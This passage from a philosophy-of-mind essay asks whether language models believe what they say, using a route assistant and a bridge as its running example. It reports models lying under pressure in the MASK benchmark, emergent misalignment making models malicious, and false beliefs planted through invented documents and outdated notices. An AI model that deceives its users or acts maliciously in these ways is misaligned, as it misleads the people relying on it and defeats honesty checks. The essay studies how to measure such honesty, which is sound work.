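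Interpretationists have a more direct argument for attributing beliefs to characters. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, compare a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game as well from what Roberta and Callum believe and want as from the beliefs of the queen and the bard, so we don't need to count four minds. Keeling and Street think a chat is different because the model behind the character, unlike Roberta, has no coherent psychology of its own, and the character is the simplest explanation of the conversation. The character is also more than a product of the user's imagination, unlike the mind that the castaway in the film *Cast Away* gives his volleyball. Two people who tested Walt would correct their guesses about him in the same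 direction, but they would have no reason to agree about what the ball thinks.

The argument assumes there is no player with views of its own. If the model kept representing the bridge as open while Walt said "closed", and that representation helped predict what the model did next, the case would look more like Roberta and the queen. Researchers can look for this kind of mismatch between what the model represents and what Walt says.

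### What a model represents while it plays Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play people who held beliefs we now know to be false. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic ones, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have accepted (for Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, if a model treats them differently, the persona should be the reason.

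The lightest methods they used to induce the personas were a prompt describing the character and a set of biographical questions and answers, neither of which alters the weights. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 300 in-character answers per persona. The most thorough method for creating a character, Open Character Training, starts from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the account over its own out-of-character ones, then trains it on descriptions of itself written as the character. For comparison, the researchers used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, in this case giving harmful medical advice, makes it malicious in general.

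They then made three measurements. A truth probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the model's average for ordinary falsehoods and 1 its average for ordinary truths. In the challenge test, they put the false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the downstream test, they asked a further question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true. Another model judged the replies. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

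| Training | Movement of the probe score towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | about 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When asked who they were, the fine-tuned models answered in character 98.4% of the time. Yet their scores for the false beliefs of the period ended up at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for things that were believed then and are still true. They defended those true statements 64.9% of the time, so they did not simply give in to any objection. Often they withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. This is a problem for the view that the persona believes in the aether, because the persona itself gave up the belief at the first objection.

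Open Character Training had a deeper effect, and models trained this way were also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts unknown in the persona's era. The effects were weaker on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, which defended 41.6% of claims.

The misaligned models in the last row of the table were tested on other kinds of statement, such as denials of historical atrocities, praise for the people responsible, and conspiracy theories. The 0.28 is the average for the first two kinds, where the probe scores moved most, while the 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories. These models also often defended plain falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", although their probe scores for such statements hardly moved. Defending a claim is therefore weak evidence of belief without supporting evidence from the probe. The 0.12 for Open Character Training is also not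 quite the same measure as the 0.05 above it. Elsewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as the rise in probe scores for falsehoods the era accepted, relative to those it rejected, in a middle layer. In a deeper layer, the figure is 0.20.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between playing a character and emergent misalignment. A model trained on 7,049 examples to be Ada Lovelace moved by 0.17 and defended 3.3% of its claims, while a misaligned model trained on the same number of examples moved by 0.44 and defended 45.8%.

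### Why each altered model needed its own probe

Fine-tuning can change which direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the old and new directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a deep layer of Llama, the cosine was 0.82 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. They therefore trained a new probe on each altered model, using the same simple facts, and reset the scale so that 0 and 1 again stood for that model's ordinary falsehoods and truths. Prompts don't change the weights, so the original probe was good enough for prompted models.

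The size of the measured shift depended heavily on the probe. For Open Character Training, the original probe measured a shift of 0.04, and the new one measured 0.20. When the researchers kept the old direction but reset the scale on the altered model, they measured 0.39, so an outdated scale explains much of the low reading. For the misaligned models, the old probe measured a larger shift than the new one. A reading of the assistant's activations is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has checked the probe on the version of the model that is talking to the driver.

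Other work complicates the finding that light role-play changes little. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that what a truth direction marks as true depends on the persona the model has adopted. Sturgeon and colleagues also saw some sign of this. Every method raised the scores of falsehoods accepted in the era relative to those rejected in it, though the accepted falsehoods mostly still scored well below truths. Until someone runs both experiments on the same models, a researcher shouldn't assume that a probe measures the model's view rather than the character's. She could test the probe on facts that the character gets wrong and the notice doesn't mention.

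### The verdict on the bridge

Suppose she has done this, the probe still marks "The bridge is open" as true, and the assistant has plotted the driver a route across the bridge. Whether "the AI" believes the bridge is open still depends on what "the AI" refers to.

| Entity | Does it believe that the bridge is open tonight? |
|---|---|
| The weights | They hold no view, because the developers fixed them before the notice existed |
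| The running copy | It has no single view, since it may be processing other chats with other notices |
| The virtual instance | Probably yes, because it represents the bridge as open and uses this to plan the route |
| The thread | Yes if its plans count for more than its words, and if any new model reads the notice the same way |
| Walt | No, he believes that it is closed |
| The company | It holds no view, unless someone there has considered this bridge |

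Anyone who attributes a belief should first name the entity that holds it. If a persona's statement and the model's representation disagree, they should report both: "Speaking as Walt, the assistant said that the bridge was closed. The model's activations represented the bridge as open, and its route crossed the bridge." Readers with different accounts of belief can all use that report, whereas they couldn't tell whether "the AI believes the bridge is open" describes the persona or the model.

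Naming the entity also prevents a mistake about honesty. Honesty is agreement between what a system says and what it believes, so the statement and the belief must belong to the same entity. Someone who takes the statement from Walt and the belief from the virtual instance will count all role-play as lying. Here the driver asked for Walt and knows she is hearing a character. If the company had put Walt into a hidden prompt and presented him as a source of traffic information, his words and the probe's reading could be the same, but the company would have misled her.

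## Testing whether social practice is enough to fix content

If the company had misled the driver by hiding Walt in a prompt, she could complain about what he told her without knowing anything about the model's activations. On the strongest version of the social-normative account, she wouldn't need to know about them to fully understand what his words meant either. The practice of making claims and answering for them would fix both what a claim means and when it is correct, even if the model had no state that tracked the bridge and no causal chain led back to it. One way to test this account is to look for a claim that everyone in the practice gets wrong.

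### When everyone is wrong

"The bridge is open to lorries" is a poor example here, because the traffic authority can close a bridge by announcing that it is closed. A bridge's strength doesn't depend on announcements. Suppose the engineers, the authority, the drivers and the assistant all agree that Harbour Road Bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry, but a crack that nobody has found means that it can't. The objection goes like this:

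1. If nothing beyond the practice is needed, a claim is correct whenever everyone in the practice treats it as correct.
2. Everyone treats "The bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry" as correct.
3. The claim is false.
4. So something beyond the practice is needed.

Brandom reads the philosopher Crispin Wright as accepting the first premise. Wu quotes Wright's 1980 remark that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". Brandom holds that a whole community can misapply a concept, so he has to reject the premise.

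A defender of social practice could also say that the practice determines what it takes for a bridge to carry a lorry, while the steel determines whether a particular bridge can. This seems sensible, but people have applied these words to only a limited number of bridges, and their practice must somehow determine what it takes for the words to be true of all the others.

### Kripke's Wittgenstein

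Saul Kripke raised the problem of what fixes meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both meanings. Her dispositions don't settle which she meant either, since they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. Kripke also considers an adding machine, but any real machine can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer meant it to do. A language model's weights raise the same difficulty, because they determine which answers it gives without settling which answers it should give.

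Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about an individual considered alone makes it true that she means plus. We can still describe when people say that she does, which is when her answers agree with theirs often enough for them to trust her with sums. Kripke explicitly denied that the right answer is whatever the community gives, though many readers take the argument that way. A community theory of that kind would only replace one person's dispositions with many people's, which are also finite and also include mistakes. On Kripke's reading, agreement explains how we come to credit each other with rules, but it doesn't make 125 the right answer to 68 + 57.

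### Brandom's reply

Brandom rejects the idea of a community verdict. Each scorekeeper separates the commitments she attributes to others from those she undertakes herself. If an officer finds the crack, he attributes to everyone else a commitment to the claim that the bridge is strong enough, and undertakes the opposite commitment himself. For him, what everyone else treats as correct differs from what is correct. Anyone can take this position towards another person, everyone else at once, or her own past self, and no one's position is privileged.

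He uses the same difference in perspective to explain what it is for a claim to be *about* something. In an example Wu retells, a constable believes that the man he saw hurrying through a dark courtyard is a fugitive. An inspector knows that the man was the Croaker, a harmless villager. The inspector can report that the constable believes of the Croaker that he is a fugitive, though the constable, who knows the Croaker well, would never say so. Philosophers call this a *de re* report, as opposed to a *de dicto* report, which describes the belief in terms the believer would accept.

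The same applies to the assistant. Suppose it says, "The bridge you crossed last Tuesday can carry a 20-tonne lorry," wrongly assuming that she used Harbour Road Bridge. She had driven a van over Mill Bridge, which has a 7.5-tonne limit. The officer can report that the assistant claims *of Mill Bridge* that it can carry a 20-tonne lorry. The words after "of" come from his own commitments and identify the bridge to inspect. Brandom explains the relation between the assistant's words and Mill Bridge by the role of such reports in scorekeeping, rather than explaining the report by a prior relation between the two.

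Wu argues that this secures only a weak kind of objectivity and has a drawback. Brandom says that people's attitudes institute what a speaker is committed to. But to find out whether the claim about Mill Bridge is correct, the officer has to examine the bridge, not anyone's attitude. A follower of Brandom can answer that the officer's view of the bridge is one more commitment, which others can score. This answer works as long as somebody disagrees. Before anyone finds the crack in Harbour Road Bridge, every scorekeeper has the same entry, and although each can allow that they may all be wrong, only the crack makes that entry wrong.

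Brandom could accept this, since he never held that people's attitudes determine whether a bridge stands. The reply explains why people who keep score on one another need to distinguish what is correct from what everyone accepts. But it doesn't show that the strong claim is true, because the practice now determines only what would count against a claim about a bridge, such as its collapse under a 20-tonne lorry, and the rest depends on how the world is.

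### Telling truth apart from warrant

Hale and Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, doubt that the practice can settle even that much using only commitment and entitlement. (The second author is the same Wright.) They separate two questions that they suspect Brandom of running together. One is how a claim can be open to two kinds of assessment, for truth and for warrant, given that people may have excellent grounds for a falsehood. The other is how a claim can be about the world and not about the speaker's own situation. Compare:

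- *s*: "The bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry."
- *w*: "I am now entitled to say that the bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry."
- *n*: "Nobody knows anything about how strong the bridge is."

The third claim conflicts with *w* but not with *s*, because a bridge that nobody has examined may still be strong. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. Let $C(n)$ be the situations in which a speaker is committed to *n*, and $E(s)$ and $E(w)$ those in which she is entitled to *s* and to *w*. If anyone entitled to *s* is also entitled to *w*, and the reverse, then $E(s) = E(w)$, and so

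$$C(n) \cap E(w) = \varnothing \iff C(n) \cap E(s) = \varnothing$$

Either *n* conflicts with both claims or it conflicts with neither. The definition gives the wrong result, and Brandom can't repair it by appealing to what the claims mean, since meaning is what he is trying to explain.

He might deny that $E(s) = E(w)$, since a reliable judge of bridges could be entitled to *s* without having any reason to think herself reliable. Hale and Wright answer that if warrant alone separates the two claims, the extra apparatus of commitment is redundant. That is less damaging than showing that the apparatus fails, but their example about ravens is harder to deal with. "A grey raven is nesting in the Cairngorms" contradicts "All ravens are black". It doesn't contradict "We have good evidence that all ravens are black and no significant evidence against it", because it's possible that nobody has seen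 the grey one. Yet no sensible person who accepted that she was entitled to the claim about the grey raven could hold either of the other two. "All ravens are black" conflicts with what that claim says, and the claim about evidence conflicts with her being entitled to it. We need to know what the claims say before we can draw this distinction.

Hale and Wright would start from superassertibility instead. A claim is superassertible if some evidence within reach supports it and that support would survive any amount of further checking. The engineers' reports support "The bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry", but that support wouldn't survive a scan that revealed the crack. So the claim is not superassertible, even though everyone accepts it.

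Brandom suspects that superassertibility faces a dilemma. If better information can include new false beliefs, then for any claim, some false belief could undermine its support, and nothing would be superassertible. If it can't, the definition relies on truth. Hale and Wright reply that new beliefs need only be warranted, and that as warranted beliefs accumulate, it gets harder for false ones to gain enough support to undermine other claims. They add that relying on truth would be a fault only in an analysis of truth, which they aren't offering.

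This is the better repair for someone who wants to explain correctness through practice, because it allows everyone to be wrong. But what further checking would reveal depends on the crack, so the standard again relies on facts about the world as well as on practice. Some facts also leave no evidence. Either a lorry crossed the bridge on a certain night in 1950 or none did, but if every trace is gone, neither claim is superassertible.

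### Whether scorekeepers need contentful attitudes first

To write "The bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry" on the assistant's page, the officer has to take the assistant to be committed to that particular claim. That attitude looks like a belief, which has its own content. If content comes from commitments, and commitments come from people attributing them, then the officer's attitude needs content before the practice has supplied any. A second scorekeeper could attribute commitments to the officer, but her attitude would need content too, which would require a third scorekeeper. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post, says Brandom himself saw that his project would be circular if normative attitudes depended on prior content.

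Brandom replies that the earliest attitudes are things people do. He imagines a community whose members use sticks to beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing the right kind of leaf. They treat entering without the leaf as wrong, and they don't need a word or a thought for "wrong" to do so. Keeping score on claims would be a more elaborate practice of the same sort.

But the beatings fit more than one rule. Beating someone who did show the leaf may be a mistake, or the rule may have an unstated exception. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, presents norms implicit in practice as Brandom's way to avoid both regularism and the regress of rules. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that calling the norms implicit doesn't free Brandom from this dilemma, even as he understands it.

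Brandom's final position is that it is norms all the way down, so whether a beating was correct is itself a normative question, and he doesn't promise an answer in terms of behaviour alone. This stops the regress but raises a problem, which MacFarlane's distinction between strong and weak pragmatism makes clear. Strong pragmatism defines notions like content entirely in terms of practice, while weak pragmatism says only that they get their significance from their connection with practice. If Brandom settles for the weak version, he loses his advantage over Davidson, whose truth-based theory is also pragmatist in the weak sense.

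The regress is not a problem in the driver's case, because the people keeping score on the assistant have attitudes that already have content. It would matter if no people were involved, as in a training method Arai and Tsugawa mention in which language models grade one another's answers. If Brandom is right about practice, a long enough exchange of this kind might give the models' states content. But if attributing a commitment requires prior content, each model must get its content from somewhere else, such as human text or its own dealings with the facts.

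### Whether representation can supply its own standard of error

Representationalists face a version of the same objection. A state that misrepresents the bridge isn't doing what it is *supposed* to do, and someone might suspect that what it is supposed to do still depends on the community.

Millikan answers that biology supplies a standard that nobody has to enforce. A beaver slaps the water with its tail at a sign of danger, and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, they still mean danger, because diving has helped beavers survive only when danger was present. For Millikan, a signal's content is what has to be true for its users to benefit from it in the way that explains why the signal exists. How often the signal is right doesn't matter, so even a whole colony could be wrong.

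Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), agrees that neither language nor a community is necessary, but he objects to deriving accuracy from biological success. Natural selection favors survival, and a nervous animal with many inaccurate perceptions may survive well. (Millikan can reply that the beavers' false alarms are still false on her account.) Burge starts from perceptual constancies. As a car drives away, its image on the retina shrinks, but we see a car of constant size. Many animals have visual systems that do this, and such systems respond to the object and not just to the stimulation. Perceptual psychology explains what these systems do by citing a kind of state, and Burge holds that having a standard of accuracy is part of being a state of that kind.

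It's unclear how much of this applies to a model that receives only text. The model would have something like a constancy if it had a state that stayed the same whether the news about the bridge came from a notice, a radio transcript or a driver's message. But Burge's theory is about perception, and reading about a bridge isn't perceiving it.

John Haugeland thought that neither biology nor social conformity was enough to fix content. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he argues that if biological function sets the standard, an animal whose organs work properly in normal conditions can't be mistaken, and if conformity sets it, neither can a community whose members all conform. Yet people can do everything properly and still be wrong about an object. Haugeland explains this by a commitment to standards for what is possible. A chess player who sees a rook move diagonally has to insist that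 someone moved illegally or that she misread the board, or else stop calling the game chess. Similarly, someone committed to the bridge as an object can't accept both "strong enough for 20 tonnes" and "buckled under 12". The assistant may well point out the conflict, but Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn", would ask whether resolving it matters to the assistant.

Haugeland's requirement is demanding, and it makes representation depend on caring, which is no easier to detect in a machine than belief. A representationalist can require less, since a thermometer that reads 15 degrees in a 20-degree room is wrong whether or not anyone cares. MacFarlane points out that truth may be a descriptive notion to which some further norm attaches. If so, being false is separate from doing something one ought not to do, and a representation needs a condition under which it is correct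 but no obligation to meet it.

That is enough to show that the community plays no part in fixing content in the beaver's case. The answer is less clear for a language model, because a social fact helps to fix a state's content if the state's function comes from what the developers meant it to track or from training on what raters accept.

### A consensus theory of truth for language models

Arai and Tsugawa think that language models suit Brandom's theory better than they suit representationalism. Models learn inferences like "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" from patterns of use, without anyone programming in the logical rules. When the language model BERT processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one of its components links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig", so a word gets its reference from other words. They acknowledge that the fit is imperfect. Brandom identifies names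 by which substitutions preserve good inferences, but models don't identify them that way. His theory also deals with whole propositions, whereas models compute with continuous quantities.

They argue against representation on the grounds that people could alter the training text and the ratings at will, so nothing guarantees a connection with the world. If every "Apples are red" in the training text became "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe the new sentence. But a child who heard only false testimony about apples would also end up with false beliefs, and we wouldn't infer that children represent nothing, since a state that bad evidence can corrupt is one that can misrepresent the world.

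They go on to propose a consensus theory of truth for conversational models. On this theory, a model's sentence is correct or incorrect in the light of the feedback that people give it, and negative feedback is a form of sanction. Feedback usually works through a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers as raters would. For one pair of answers, training reduces

$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

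where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose the raters all share the mistake about Harbour Road Bridge, and prefer "It can carry a 20-tonne lorry" to "It can't". A reward model that scores the false answer 3 points higher has a loss of about 0.05. One that scores the true answer 3 points higher has a loss of about 3.05. Training pushes towards the false answer, and nothing in the formula refers to the bridge.

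On the consensus theory as stated, the false answer is then correct for the model, and the raters haven't made a mistake. Enlarging the consensus to include the people who will one day inspect the bridge doesn't help. Either the answer was true until they changed their minds, which is hard to believe, or it was false all along because of what they would find, which replaces agreement with something like superassertibility. Arai and Tsugawa themselves rely on a standard beyond consensus when they describe the change from red to rainbow-coloured apples as a distortion of the truth. They present the theory as Brandom's, but it is closer to the community view that he rejected. Their comparison helps explain how a model learns which inferences people accept, but it doesn't give a usable account of truth.

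### Four cases

The table applies the three accounts to cases chosen to show where they differ. In each case, the question is whether the system believes that the bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry.

| Case | Social-normative account | Representational account | Interpretationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table says so, and its users challenge it and hold it to its answers | Yes, if it is enough that people treat it as committed; no, if it must follow the rules itself | No, because it only retrieves replies and has no state that stands for the bridge | Yes, if only behaviour counts |
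| A capable model plans routes over the bridge in a sealed test, and nobody holds it to account | No, because it has no standing in any practice | Yes, if a state that tracks the bridge's strength guides the routes | Yes, if the belief predicts the routes |
| A model says so because its raters rewarded a shared mistake | Yes, and the belief is false, unless agreement makes it true | Yes, and the belief is false, if the state's function is to track the bridge; no, if its function is to track what raters accept | Yes, and the belief is false, if it predicts what the model does |
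| Two models always give the same outputs, but only one has a state that represents the bridge as strong enough | Both do or neither does | Only one does | Both do, unless facts about the mechanism count |

The sealed test is awkward for the view that belief requires a place in a practice. On that view, the model would gain beliefs when the company released it to the public, even though its weights stayed the same. People do gain some statuses this way. A person becomes a juror by taking an oath, which doesn't change her abilities. But being a juror doesn't explain how she found the courthouse, and we want the model's beliefs to explain how it chose its routes while sealed. The lookup table has the opposite problem, since admitting it to the practice gives it a status that doesn't explain how it produces its replies.

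Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, traces many such disagreements to requirements that each theory adds to a shared core, in which people use the outputs to coordinate, draw inferences from them and correct them. Leighton counts language models as participants because they respond to norms, though they don't own their commitments as a responsible speaker does. Leighton advises adding a further requirement only when some purpose calls for it. The driver can follow this advice when she decides how to use the assistant's answers. A further requirement is worth adding for the models with identical outputs if an engineer intends to modify them. The engineer has a reason to care which one represents the bridge as strong enough, because the same modification could affect their answers differently.

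### Mixed accounts

Practice and representation each handle some cases badly, which is a reason to combine sources of content. Chalmers observes that information works well for perception, while use works better for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. His own theory explains the content of perception mainly by something like information, and the content of thought mainly by inferential role. He also cites a 2019 proposal by Williams, which explains the content of perception by biological function and that of thought by interpretation.

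In the assistant's case, a state that responds to the words "20 tonnes" in a notice would get its content from the information it carries, and a state for "strong enough" would get its content from its inferential connections to states for weights, limits and routes. A mixed account like this needn't mention other people, because the inferences can all take place inside one system. So a philosopher can accept that inferential role fixes the content of thoughts and still reject Brandom's claim that only a social practice can supply it.

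Social practice could still fix what the assistant's words mean, as it does on the combined view O'Shea finds in Sellars. "Open to lorries" is a good candidate for this, because being open is partly a legal status, and a system needs some grasp of notices and authorities to represent it. "Strong enough" is a weaker candidate because it depends less on institutions.

A mixed account still needs a way to decide whether the assistant's state is about the notice or the bridge, since the information it carries suggests the notice and its use suggests the bridge. Chalmers's division doesn't settle this, because it isn't clear whether reading a notice is more like perceiving or thinking. On the night before anyone finds the crack, the state is false if it is about the bridge. If it is about the notice, it is accurate, and the assistant's only mistake is trusting what it reads.

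## Judging whether a stated belief is accurate

Whether the assistant is wrong about Harbour Road Bridge therefore depends on which proposition we take its state to represent. Its words are ambiguous in the same way, because "It can carry a 20-tonne lorry" could be a claim about the bridge's steel or a report of the traffic authority's listing. To judge the assistant's accuracy, we first have to decide which proposition to assess, and can then work through four more steps.

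1. Fix the proposition. Write out the assistant's claim in full, as a scorekeeper would, and note any probability it gave. "The bridge should be fine" needs a follow-up question before anyone can score it.
2. Check the proposition against the world, using a source that the assistant didn't rely on. Someone who checks a claim against the notice it came from learns only whether the assistant copied it correctly.
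3. Check the support that the assistant offers for the claim.
4. Estimate what the assistant believes, from its behaviour in several tasks, its activations, or both. "No belief" has to be a possible result. Whoever makes the estimate shouldn't know the outcome of step 2, because it could influence them.
5. Compare the statement with the belief, and the belief with the world.

### Which steps each account allows

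A follower of Brandom can take the first three steps. For Brandom, to call a claim true is to endorse it. An officer who says "That's true" uses "that" to pick up the assistant's sentence and asserts it on his own behalf. He still has to look at the bridge to be entitled to that assertion. Arai and Tsugawa point out that inferentialists explain reference similarly, comparing it to how "that book" picks up a title mentioned earlier in the sentence.

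The officer also asks whether the assistant was entitled to its claim. This is separate from whether he endorses the claim, as the case of the out-of-date notice showed.

On this account, no separate state lies behind the assistant's statement, so the officer can do little in step 4. He can only check the statement against the assistant's other commitments, which an insincere claim may contradict.

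A representationalist can take steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and has to measure both how well the system's statements match its beliefs (honesty) and how well its beliefs match the world (accuracy). Step 3 matters less here, because the reasons an assistant gives are further statements, which may have nothing to do with the state that produced the answer.

### A hundred claims

Suppose the traffic authority asks the assistant 100 yes-or-no questions about bridges, and someone can measure perfectly what it believes. Its beliefs are true in 85 cases, and its statement matches its belief in 90. In each of the ten mismatches, exactly one of the two is true, because the questions are yes-or-no. The belief is true in eight of the mismatches, and the statement is true in the other two. The assistant therefore makes 85 − 8 + 2 = 79 true statements.

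| | Statement true | Statement false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief true | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| Belief false | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The officer also finds that the assistant adequately supported 60 of its claims, 54 of which are true. Of the other 40 claims, 25 are true.

Someone who checks only whether the statements are true would give the assistant a score of 79%. The officer would endorse the same 79 claims, but would say that the assistant was entitled to only 54 of them. He would also count it as entitled to six false claims. Asking for support still helps him, because 90% of supported claims are true, compared with 62.5% of unsupported ones.

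A representationalist would report that the assistant is honest in 90% of cases and has true beliefs in 85%. On this account, 13 of the 21 false statements are honest mistakes, and in the other 8 the assistant believed the truth and stated the opposite. Better information about bridges could correct the 13 mistakes but not the other 8. If developers made the assistant perfectly honest without changing its beliefs, its true statements would rise from 79 to 85. A second assistant with 79 true beliefs that reported all its beliefs faithfully would also score 79%, and nobody could tell the two apart by checking their statements alone.

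Real measurements of belief contain errors. Suppose a probe misreads the belief in 5% of cases, independently of everything else. A real match then looks like a match 95% of the time, and a real mismatch looks like one 5% of the time, so the apparent match rate is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The researcher would see 14 mismatches instead of 10. On average, 4.5 of them would be probe errors, so nearly a third of the apparent lies would not be real. If she knows the error rate $e$, she can recover the real match rate from the apparent rate $a$ as $(a - e)/(1 - 2e)$, which here is 0.81/0.90 = 0.90, but she still won't know which of the 14 mismatches are real. The correction also assumes that the probe's errors are independent. A probe that tended to follow the wording of the answer would hide mismatches and make the assistant look more honest than it is.

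### Claims with a probability

The assistant might say that it is 90% sure that the bridge is open while its degree of belief is only 0.6. If the bridge turns out to be closed, we can grade both numbers with the Brier score, which for a single claim is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The statement scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the belief scores 0.6² = 0.36, so the belief was a good deal less wrong than the statement. The difference of 0.3 between the two probabilities is a shortfall in honesty, whatever the state of the bridge.

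One claim isn't enough to show that the assistant should have said 0.6. If the bridge had been open, stating 0.9 would have scored 0.01, better than the 0.16 for stating 0.6. But if 60% of all the claims the assistant believes to degree 0.6 are true, stating 0.9 each time would average 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, while stating 0.6 would average 0.24, which is the best average any one number could get.

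Researchers can use the Brier score to encourage people to report what they really think. Herrmann and Levinstein describe paying someone a dollar minus the Brier score of their forecast, so that a person who wants the most money on average should report their actual degree of belief. They doubt that this works on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. The score can still be used to grade an assistant's stated probabilities, but promising payment based on it gives the assistant no clear reason to be sincere.

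The 0.6 has to come from another source. The degree of belief that best explains the model's decisions, as in Smolin and Wilder's study, is a better source than a probe's raw score, which isn't a credence. This estimate would be unfair to a model whose decisions drew on knowledge that the estimate missed. Smolin and Wilder checked for this by testing whether a model's decisions contained information about the real outcome beyond that in the inferred degree of belief. Capable models' decisions usually contained little additional information.

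### Attributions that assume the truth

The figure of 85% true beliefs is informative only if the researcher didn't use the truth to decide what the assistant believes. Two common methods do use it. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity assumes that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, and a researcher usually chooses the probe that best separates true statements from false ones. If either then concludes that the assistant's beliefs are mostly true, they have partly assumed their conclusion.

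In the extreme case, the probe tracks whether claims are true, regardless of what the assistant believes. For the 100 claims, it would show 100 true beliefs, 79 of which match the assistant's statements. All 13 honest mistakes would look like lies, and the two statements that were true by luck would look honest. The circularity therefore makes the assistant's beliefs look more accurate than they are and also distorts the measure of its honesty.

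Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their accuracy condition is close to the principle of charity, but they apply it only to suitable questions. An interpreter learning a foreign language starts with questions like whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy for later. Similarly, a researcher can calibrate a probe on settled facts, stop adjusting it, and then apply it to claims about bridges. The method then doesn't guarantee that the assistant's beliefs about bridges will come out true. The researcher still has to assume that the probe detects the same thing in the bridge claims as in the settled facts. This assumption is hardest to check for disputed claims, where people most want to use the probe, because a claim like "Most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins" is too disputed to go in the calibration set.

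Settled facts also provide very few false beliefs for training and testing a probe. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 98% of true beliefs but only 60% of false ones. On a test set where 99% of the model's beliefs are true, it would misclassify only about 2% of them, which looks excellent. On the 100 claims, it would misclassify 6 of the 15 false beliefs as true, and the model's measured accuracy would be about 89% instead of the actual 85%.

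The remedy is to test the probe on known errors. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that researchers control a model's evidence and could, like Descartes's demon, trick it into terrible beliefs. One way is to train a model on invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues did. The traffic authority could do it more easily by giving the assistant an out-of-date notice. The researcher can use such tests to estimate the probe's error rates for true and false beliefs separately, and correct for both. However, a planted error may look different inside the model from one that it picked up in ordinary training.

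Interpretationists can allow for false beliefs by using Lewis's version of charity, which tells the interpreter to ascribe the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training. This version assumes that beliefs are reasonable, not that they are true. If an assistant has been given an outdated notice, the interpreter therefore ascribes to it the false belief that the notice supports. Reasonableness is usually hard to test, but it is easy to test with a planted notice because the tester knows what the notice would lead a sensible reader to believe.

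### The MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They avoided the circularity by leaving truth out of their definition of belief. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.

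The dataset has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private so that developers can't train on them. Each example contains a proposition, the correct answer, a pressure prompt written by a person to give the model a reason to lie, and neutral prompts on the same subject. A pressure prompt might ask for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. The researchers send the pressure prompt and record the reply. Separately, they ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. Another language model identifies the answer each reply gives to the proposition, and a program compares these answers.

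The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as honest if it agrees. They record cases separately when the model evades the question or its neutral answers are inconsistent. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

The study covered 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Among the ten whose rates the paper lists, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although highly capable models usually had over 70% accuracy on the neutral questions. Across 27 of the models, more training compute correlated strongly with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less strongly with lower honesty (−0.60),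 a difference that a single "truthfulness" score would not have shown.

Developers can raise these scores without teaching a model any new facts. Instructing Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points, and adjusting the internal representations of Llama-2-13B raised its score by 13.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three ways of changing the activations of Llama 3.3 70B raised its share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

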